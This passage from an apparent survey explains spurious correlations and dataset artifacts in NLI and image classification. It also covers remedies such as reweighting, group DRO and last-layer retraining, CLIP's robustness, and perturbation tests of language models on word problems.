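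One data filtering method keeps only "ambiguous" examples, on which a model's confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training. Earlier work had found that models trained on the ambiguous examples in SNLI generalised better. Gardner and colleagues found that this subset had far fewer artifacts than a random sample of the same size, among both strong and slight clues.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that filtering can create new clues. If developers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in entailed and neutral pairs and become a clue to those labels. Filtering can also remove useful examples, such as those from which a model can learn that a dog is an animal. When a clue is nearly perfect, filtering leaves few examples. Only 13 of the 2,381 pairs with "nobody" are not contradictions, so developers could keep at most 18 pairs if they deleted enough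 to give the three labels equal shares.

Serrano and colleagues kept all the examples but changed how much each one counted in training. They chose the weights to spread each common word as evenly as possible across the labels. This greatly reduced the bias of single words in three of the four datasets, including SNLI. The models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased but still relied on the old clues.

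The researchers suggest two reasons. First, a few unusual examples provide little variety, however heavily they are weighted. To balance "nobody" alone, each of the 13 exceptions would need, on average, about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. Second, reweighting had strengthened the links between labels and pairs of neighbouring words, so a capable model could recover much of the original pattern from those pairs. The researchers conclude that changing the data is unlikely to be enough.

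*Adversarial NLI* (2019) set its writers a harder task, asking them over three rounds to write hypotheses that would fool a current model. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did much worse on this dataset than on SNLI, because the hypotheses contained fewer clues to the answer. In the second and third rounds, however, even a strong model of the time gained little from seeing both sentences, scoring about 43% compared with about 42% from the hypothesis alone.

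### Do single words carry meaning?

Several critics accept that datasets contain artifacts but deny that every link between a word and a label is one. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examines sentences such as "The pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious." If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "delicious" will predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with another food leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and positive reviews will probably fail in a city where the pizza is bad, whereas the link for "delicious" will fail only if people start using the word differently.

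The strict definition treats both as spurious. Eisenstein shows how demanding this is using a toy grammar in which a writer can express approval directly ("was delicious") or by negation ("wasn't disappointing"). For every word to be uninformative, reviewers would have to negate exactly half the time in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, which real reviewers don't do. If nine in ten reviews of each kind use the direct form, "delicious" indicates a positive review 90% of the time, even if the data were collected without bias. More complicated grammars add more such conditions, so perfectly balanced language is extremely rare.

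Gardner and colleagues had already conceded that "amazing" is a useful guide to real reviews, so part of the dispute is about purpose. A developer who wants accurate labels has no reason to discard the word, but a researcher testing comprehension does. Eisenstein's criticism still applies to the test: a high *z* doesn't distinguish "pizza" from "delicious", so someone who knows the subject has to decide which links are likely to fail. The test can narrow the search, because in Eisenstein's analysis a harmful link like the one for "pizza" always makes the word informative.

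In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), Joshi, Pan and He distinguish between words that are necessary for a label and words that are sufficient for it. One of their examples pairs the premise that a difference adds up to a large sum over time with the hypothesis that it will not grow. The word "not" is necessary for the label "contradiction", in the sense that replacing it would probably change the answer. It isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence won't usually produce a contradiction. The name of a film's director is neither necessary nor sufficient for a favourable review.

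Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature using MultiNLI. They planted an irrelevant feature by adding two exclamation marks, mostly to neutral examples. They also studied a natural feature, word overlap, which is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise and is often necessary for entailment. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained a model on examples with the feature and tested it on examples without it, and then did the reverse. Accuracy changed little with the exclamation marks but a lot with word overlap. In a second experiment, they erased each feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Erasing the exclamation marks did little harm, while erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the difficult pairs.

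Their study also reports a clear competency failure on HANS, a set of test pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. A model might have to decide, for example, whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. On the HANS pairs without entailment, BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, was right only 12.9% of the time, and RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, 56.2%. But on MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, BERT was right 82.5% of the time and RoBERTa-large 93.6%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score on it reflects both reliance on word overlap and unfamiliarity with the grammar.

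### Why perfect balance may be the wrong aim

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words still leaves misleading clues in longer phrases. A model can memorise the four phrases in their tiny dataset as word pairs without learning what "not" does. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Removing that clue would require balancing word pairs too, and then longer combinations. They add that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would make the labels random, leaving the model nothing to learn.

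This shows that complete balance is self-defeating, though nobody had proposed going that far. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether partial balance would work, but they doubt it, partly because of what happened with filtered datasets. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense whose makers had removed examples that a model answered easily, the first models scored 47%. Within about two years, a larger model reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models keep picking up subtler clues, but the rising scores could also reflect real improvement, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

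They also argue that some of these links are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader should assume so unless the context suggests otherwise. In their view, balancing such links away would deprive a model of common sense. They would rather teach models about contexts that override the usual assumption, such as negation and sarcasm, and let them abstain when the text doesn't settle the matter. They tested a version of RoBERTa-large trained on film reviews with the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." It was 99.99% confident that the review was positive. A person would say that the writer might have been pleased or disappointed, but the model had no option to abstain.

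### Similar clues in large language models

Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggested relying less on large labelled datasets and more on general language models that need few or no examples. Practice has since moved that way. A general model is less exposed to the habits of one group of caption writers, but it is harder to test for artifacts. Its training text runs to trillions of words, mostly unlabelled, so there is no single table of words and labels on which to run the *z*-test.

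Language models now write datasets too, and their text can reveal the correct labels more than text written by people does. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the matching part of SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 training pairs, usually to contradict the caption. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three machine-written sets. The study used raw output, which many developers would filter before use.

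Researchers are still working on the original clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" always accompanies a contradiction in SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model answers confidently. Without this weighting, accuracy on SNLI was 0.2 percentage points lower. This is weak evidence either way about robustness, because the difference is small and models can use the same clues to score well on the SNLI test.

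Newer datasets often come with a hypothesis-only check. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two general models scored 77% to 88% with both sentences and 21% to 29% with the hypothesis alone, below the 33% expected from guessing. This rules out clues obvious enough for those models to use. A classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses would be a stronger test, because the models might be answering "neutral" whenever the premise is missing. Always answering "neutral" would score below 33% on the measure used, which averages over the three labels.

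Large models can pick up clues from sentence structure as well as from words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, on facts in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern but only 40% to 51% in a pattern from another area. Replacing key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", made almost no difference within the familiar pattern.

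The size of that drop is hard to interpret as a failure of understanding, because the researchers had deliberately made the sentences vague, for instance by stating only that one thing had "a fundamental association" with another. The pattern was sometimes the best clue to which fact they wanted, and a person would have had trouble without it.

Their tests on existing tasks are closer to ordinary use. When the instruction to judge a tweet's mood followed a sentence pattern from a different task, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 85% to 48%. GPT-4o's results on this task also suggested some reliance on sentence patterns. On natural language inference, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 61% to 46%, but that of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from 2025, fell only from 84% to 81%.

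Researchers can now find such clues without having to think of them first. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text, so a program can check the whole dataset for it. A second language model then edits texts to test whether the pattern changes a classifier's answer. The method can find combinations of words and features of sentence structure that a word-by-word test would miss, but someone still has to judge whether a pattern is irrelevant, like "pizza", or part of the meaning, like "not".

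## Image classifiers and familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

The background of a photograph can be a strong clue to what is in it. Cows usually stand on grass, so a program that partly relies on grass will find most cows but may miss those elsewhere. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated this risk with Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in a pasture, Clarifai's first label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" wasn't among the top five labels. One list included "mammal", and the other contained only scenery and "no person".

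Three pictures are too few to show a general pattern, so the researchers ran a larger test with images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by movement or heat. No photographer chooses the shot, and the background at each location hardly changes. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations.

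The classifier misidentified 19.1% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so that probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removed most of the background, reduced the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%. The rate at new locations was still more than twice as high, perhaps because lighting and camera angle also differ between locations.

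Some of these errors are not competency failures, because the animal is blurred, poorly lit or mostly hidden by a bush, and even biologists sometimes need the neighbouring frames to identify it.

### Household objects in unusual positions

A fairer test would use clear pictures of everyday things. Most image collections come from the web, where pictures tend to show objects in their usual places and positions. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions. A worker might have to lay a chair on its side in a bathroom and photograph it from above. The instructions covered four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations. The worker lined up the object with a box that the phone displayed in the required position.

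Almost 6,000 workers took 95,824 pictures. The researchers kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object. They released the pictures only for testing and put a one-pixel red border around each one to help people notice if any ended up in training data.

The researchers tested six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Their accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of those objects. ResNet-152, a classifier from 2016, was right on its first guess 29% of the time. In a preliminary test with a slightly different task, naming the objects in the scene, seven people were right about 95% of the time. These classifiers are long out of date, but the size of the drop made ObjectNet a standard test for later ones.

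It is less clear which of the changes lowered accuracy. For each object, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all the objects. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera angles and 20 for rotations. Ranking exaggerates these gaps because each object has only about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. The best and worst of four samples that small would typically differ by more than ten points even if the room made no difference.

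Another objection, raised in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), is that many of the pictures show several objects, but the classifiers had to label the whole scene rather than the object itself. Some "errors" may therefore be correct names for something else in the room. This and other problems with the labels explain part of the drop, but according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a substantial part remains after allowing for them.

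### Waterbirds and the background shortcut

To separate the effect of the background from everything else, researchers needed pictures in which only the background changed. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made such a dataset, called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background:

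| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier could ignore the bird and label a picture "waterbird" if it detects water and "landbird" if it doesn't. It would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%. A second classifier might use only the bird and be right 90% of the time on every background. The first would have higher average accuracy, but it would be wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Learning a rule like the first classifier's is called shortcut learning.

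Ordinary training favours such rules because it minimises the average loss, where the loss is a number that is larger the worse the model's output is. If *L*_g is the average loss within group *g*, and the group has *n*_g of the *n* training examples, then the quantity that training minimises is

average loss = Σ_g (*n*_g/*n*) *L*_g

Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or about 1.2%, so a model could fail on all of them with little effect on its average accuracy. A small improvement on landbirds in forests would change the average more.

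A large neural network can avoid this trade-off on its training data because it can fit every example. Sagawa and colleagues trained one such network, ResNet-50, until it labelled all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. One likely explanation is that the network relied on the background for most pictures and memorised the exceptions, which doesn't help with new exceptions. When the researchers restricted the network so that it could no longer fit every example, its accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% on training pictures and 21.3% on new ones.

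The measure that exposes the problem is worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy of *f* = min_g Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) | *x* is in group *g*]

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, however rare. The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. To get reliable figures for the rare groups, Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the test set. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group's result by its share of the training data.

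Worst-group accuracy is limited because somebody has to define the groups. If a model also relied on the picture's brightness, groups based on the background might not reveal it. Waterbirds is also an imperfect test of competency failures. Almost anyone can see that a mallard in a forest is a duck, but fewer people know whether a jaeger is a waterbird.

### Effective robustness

Most natural photographs have no group labels, but researchers can still compare a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set with its accuracy on a shifted one, which has a different mix of inputs. The comparison is harder to interpret than it looks because a classifier that does better on ordinary pictures usually does better on unusual ones too.

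Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points in the move while A loses five. To separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers defined effective robustness as

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function *β* gives the acc₂ expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. The researchers estimated *β* by fitting a line to the results of 78 standard ImageNet classifiers.

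The line is nearly straight if both accuracies are first put on a scale that stretches the ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. One such scale is the probit, written Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

with *a* and *b* depending on the two test sets. Suppose that *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1. A standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy would be expected to score 63.4% on the shifted test, and one with 90% would be expected to score 78.3%. Model A's effective robustness is therefore 75 − 63.4 = 11.6 points, and model B's is 76 − 78.3 = −2.3 points. A copes with the shift much better than its ordinary score predicts, and B does slightly worse.

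In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the relation holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set collected in much the same way as ImageNet. The line relating accuracy on the two explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy on the probit scale. The fit was similarly close for several collections of small images and for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source usually moved it along the line rather than above it.

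Some shifts don't follow the pattern, and for these an ordinary test score is a poor guide to performance. In one task, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The line was also a loose fit for camera-trap photographs when the models had no earlier training on ImageNet, explaining 53.6% of the variation.

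Where the line does hold, progress on ordinary tests has carried over to unusual pictures, so classifiers were not just learning one dataset's quirks. But a typical classifier is still less accurate on unusual pictures than on ordinary ones, whereas people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, according to a study that Taori and colleagues cite. An effective robustness of zero therefore means only that a model is typical of its time, not that it is as robust as people.

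Taori and colleagues then looked for models above the line among 204 ImageNet classifiers, many of which had special training against noise, blur or adversarial changes to pixels. These methods mostly gave no protection against natural shifts such as ObjectNet. Adversarial training was a partial exception, because it helped with small changes between neighbouring video frames. It raised effective robustness on one set of videos by an average of 6.7 points, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy so much that, among ResNet-50 models, accuracy on the shifted frames fell by 8.5 points.

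Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The most robust of the highly accurate models were about one to two points above the line on the shifts between datasets. One classifier trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line, so more data didn't guarantee a gain.

### Training for the worst group

If minimising average loss causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to minimise something else. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group:

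choose the parameters *θ* that minimise max_g *L*_g(*θ*)

Every training example needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land". The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight *q*_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a training example and computes the model's loss on it.
2. It multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
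3. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, making a larger adjustment if the group has a larger weight.

Groups on which the model does badly gain weight, so they have more influence on the next adjustments. When the model improves on them, the other groups' weights catch up.

Group DRO was not enough by itself, because a network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, which leaves no worst group to improve. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but it made no difference on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare.

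The method worked much better when the researchers also kept the network from fitting every training example, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping the training early. Adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss improved the results further, where *n*_g is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It shifts training toward small groups, where good results on the training data are least likely to carry over to new pictures.

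With all the settings tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, so the average error more than doubled. Some loss is expected, because the background is a useful clue when 95% of the birds are in their usual surroundings. Showing the model each group equally often gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, so most of the gain on this dataset didn't require the more elaborate algorithm.

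Requiring group labels is a serious restriction, because developers have to know about a shortcut before they can label it. But the labels can be approximate. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy on the original group where the model did worst was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

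### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this may be unnecessary. The early layers of a classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, which might reflect the shape of a beak or the presence of water. For each label, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

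The researchers trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original pictures to 93.7% on the grey background. For a network whose training data contained no exceptions, it rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but in the original pictures the background sometimes influenced their answers more than the bird did. These were failures of performance, not competence, in the terms used for the car-wash question.

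Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features and replaces the last layer. They first train a network on all the data in the ordinary way. They then take a small labelled set that the network hasn't trained on, keep everything in its smallest group, and pick the same number of examples at random from each of the other groups. Finally, they train a new last layer on this balanced set. The background no longer predicts the label there, so the new layer would gain little accuracy by relying heavily on it. They made ten such random selections, trained a new last layer on each, and averaged the results.

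The table compares both remedies with ordinary training. MultiNLI is the language dataset in which negation words are a clue to contradiction. Each study trained its own baseline, so the changes from baseline are more informative than the differences between studies.

| Dataset | Study and method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO | 63.7% → 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
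| Waterbirds | Kirichenko and colleagues, last layer | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO | 47.8% → 88.9% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| CelebA | Kirichenko and colleagues, last layer | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO | 66.4% → 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Kirichenko and colleagues, last layer | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |

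Retraining the last layer takes much less computation, only minutes even for a large dataset once the features have been computed. It also needs group labels only for the small balanced set. But it can use only the information that the earlier layers have kept. Kirichenko and colleagues ran into this limit with artificial pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the label in training, they could not recover good information about the vehicle from the features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several datasets by using features from all the layers.

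ObjectNet may be a case where the missing information matters. Barbu and colleagues had already retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures, as a one-time exception to their rule against training on them. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures of each object, and to only 50% with 64. Perhaps the network had never learned features that identify a kettle lying on its side, though 64 pictures may also be too few to learn from.

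Both remedies protect only the groups that developers have defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when researchers changed the mix of species within the rarest Waterbirds group, although the task and backgrounds stayed the same. The researchers' own method, which is designed for changes within groups as well as between them, performed better.

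### Places the model has never seen

In Waterbirds, every group in the test set also appears in the training data, even if rarely. But in the camera-trap data, the new locations don't appear in the training data at all. Methods for this second problem are called domain generalisation. They typically involve training a model on data from several environments to try to capture what those environments have in common.

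Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, checked whether these methods work. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. That choice is a particular problem, because a developer who picks the version that does best in the new environment has used information that wouldn't be available in practice. The researchers tested nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results on all seven.

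*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports later results for five of the datasets, including one made from Beery and colleagues' photographs. The researchers chose the final models without using the test environment.

| Training method | Camera traps | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work in the same way everywhere | 47.6% | 61.6% |
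| Group DRO, with environments as groups | 43.2% | 60.9% |
| Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples | 47.9% | 63.4% |
| MLDG, which rehearses moving to a new environment | 47.7% | 63.6% |

The best of these methods gained 0.3 points on average. On the camera traps, the largest gain was 1.8 points, about the size of the uncertainty in the result for ordinary training. Group DRO, which had done well on Waterbirds, was the worst of the five. The two results are compatible because training a model to work equally well at every known location gives it no information about what a new location will look like. The results give strong reason to doubt small gains over a carelessly trained baseline, though they don't prove that no special method can work.

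### Broader training data

A larger improvement came from changing the training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes an image's list similar to the list for its own text and different from the lists for text that accompanied other images.

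To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP chooses the description most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training examples for the task. It therefore cannot learn the links between objects and backgrounds that are peculiar to ImageNet's training set.

On seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. For example, if a standard classifier lost 40 points, a 75% reduction would leave a loss of 10. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, and *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) notes that CLIP lost some accuracy on ImageNet itself. Still, the reduction was far larger than the one or two points that Taori and colleagues had found a year earlier.

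CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in both its data and its use of language, so either could have explained its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports an experiment that separated the two. Using ImageNet pictures whose original captions were available, the researchers trained some models on the captions, as CLIP does, and others on the usual category labels. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. This is good evidence that the variety of CLIP's images mattered more than the captions. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* argues that captions do help, so the question was not fully settled.

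If CLIP does better because of its 400 million training images, they might help in two ways. A model that has seen cows in many surroundings may learn to ignore the surroundings, and so identify cows in places it has never seen. Or the images may already include plenty of cows on beaches, so a beach is no longer unfamiliar. In that case, a test such as ObjectNet would be less of a shift for CLIP than for a classifier trained on ImageNet. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to label holiday photographs, but it is very important for a camera in a new hospital or forest if the web contains few similar pictures.

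The caption experiment shows only that the source of the images makes a difference, so it doesn't distinguish these explanations. A direct test would be to remove everything that resembles the test pictures from the training data and retrain the model. Without such a test, a high score on an older shift dataset is weak evidence that a web-trained model could handle a truly new setting.

### Results from 2026

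More recent tests deliberately pair objects with conflicting surroundings. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available models that, like CLIP, match images with text. One test, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures of a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup truck, on a city or country background. Each picture also includes a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, beside the car. The hardest of the eight combinations are those in which both the background and the second object suggest the wrong type of car.

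High accuracy on ImageNet didn't ensure high accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50%. The model that scored 31.2% was evidently relying on the surroundings or the second object in many of the pictures.

The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how closely various properties of a model were related to its accuracy. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

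| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better on ImageNet but not on UrbanCars. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average. However, the larger model did better in 12 of the comparisons and worse in 13, so the effect of size seems unpredictable rather than harmful.

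The amount of training data was a better guide, and Sarridis and colleagues also emphasise its quality. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The researchers attribute the whole gap to filtering, but that claim is too strong because the averages cover different types of network. Models trained on two other curated datasets of about the same size averaged 62.8% and 49.7%, the second of which is below the unfiltered result. Some filtering methods may help a lot, but filtering in general is not a reliable remedy.

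These results don't settle how well the general assistants of late 2026 would do, because the largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters and the researchers left out proprietary systems. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that models which answer questions about pictures may still rely on backgrounds, even when the object is missing or unclear. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the camera-trap photographs from 2018, pairing them with pictures from the African savanna to test whether a model that works on one continent also works on another.

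ImageNet's wrong labels also complicate comparisons between such assistants and older classifiers. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures and allowed more than one right answer where a picture showed several objects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82.4% on the new labels, up from 76.4% on the old ones, while EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. On pictures with a single new label that contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%, which suggests that EVA-02 had learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

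Such errors can distort effective robustness, because the calculation starts from ordinary accuracy. On the illustrative line used earlier, raising a model's ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4% raises its expected shifted accuracy by about eight points. If its actual shifted accuracy doesn't change, its effective robustness falls by the same amount. Part of the apparent advantage of broadly trained models could therefore come from wrong labels on the ordinary test, which lower their measured accuracy more than that of classifiers trained on ImageNet.

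## Simple word problems with small changes

The numbers or wording of a word problem can change without changing its logic, and a person who can solve one version can usually solve the others. Researchers use such variants to check whether a language model can solve a type of problem or only particular versions of it.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on a short puzzle. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? If all the siblings have the same parents, each brother has Alice's sisters plus Alice herself:

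number of sisters = *M* + 1

The number of brothers is irrelevant. The researchers used four versions, which also differ in whether brothers or sisters come first:

| Version | Alice has | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other developers, with at least 30 attempts for each version and type of prompt. One prompt asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully, and a third allowed only the final answer. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, was right nearly every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3, whichever prompt it got. With 60 attempts at each version, the standard error of each success rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points, so chance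 cannot explain a difference of nearly 100 points.

GPT-4's average of 48% hides this pattern. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most of the other conventional models averaged below 40%, and some never answered correctly.

The researchers then kept the opening sentence but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (*N*), how many siblings Alice has (*N* + *M*), or how many girls there are in total (*M* + 1). Models that had almost always failed the original did well on all three. The question about girls has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition, but it doesn't require considering the family from a brother's position, so the models probably went wrong at that step.

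### School arithmetic from templates

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea in *GSM-Symbolic* to 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They turned each question into a template with blanks for names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

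In a second test, each question includes an added sentence that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
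|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

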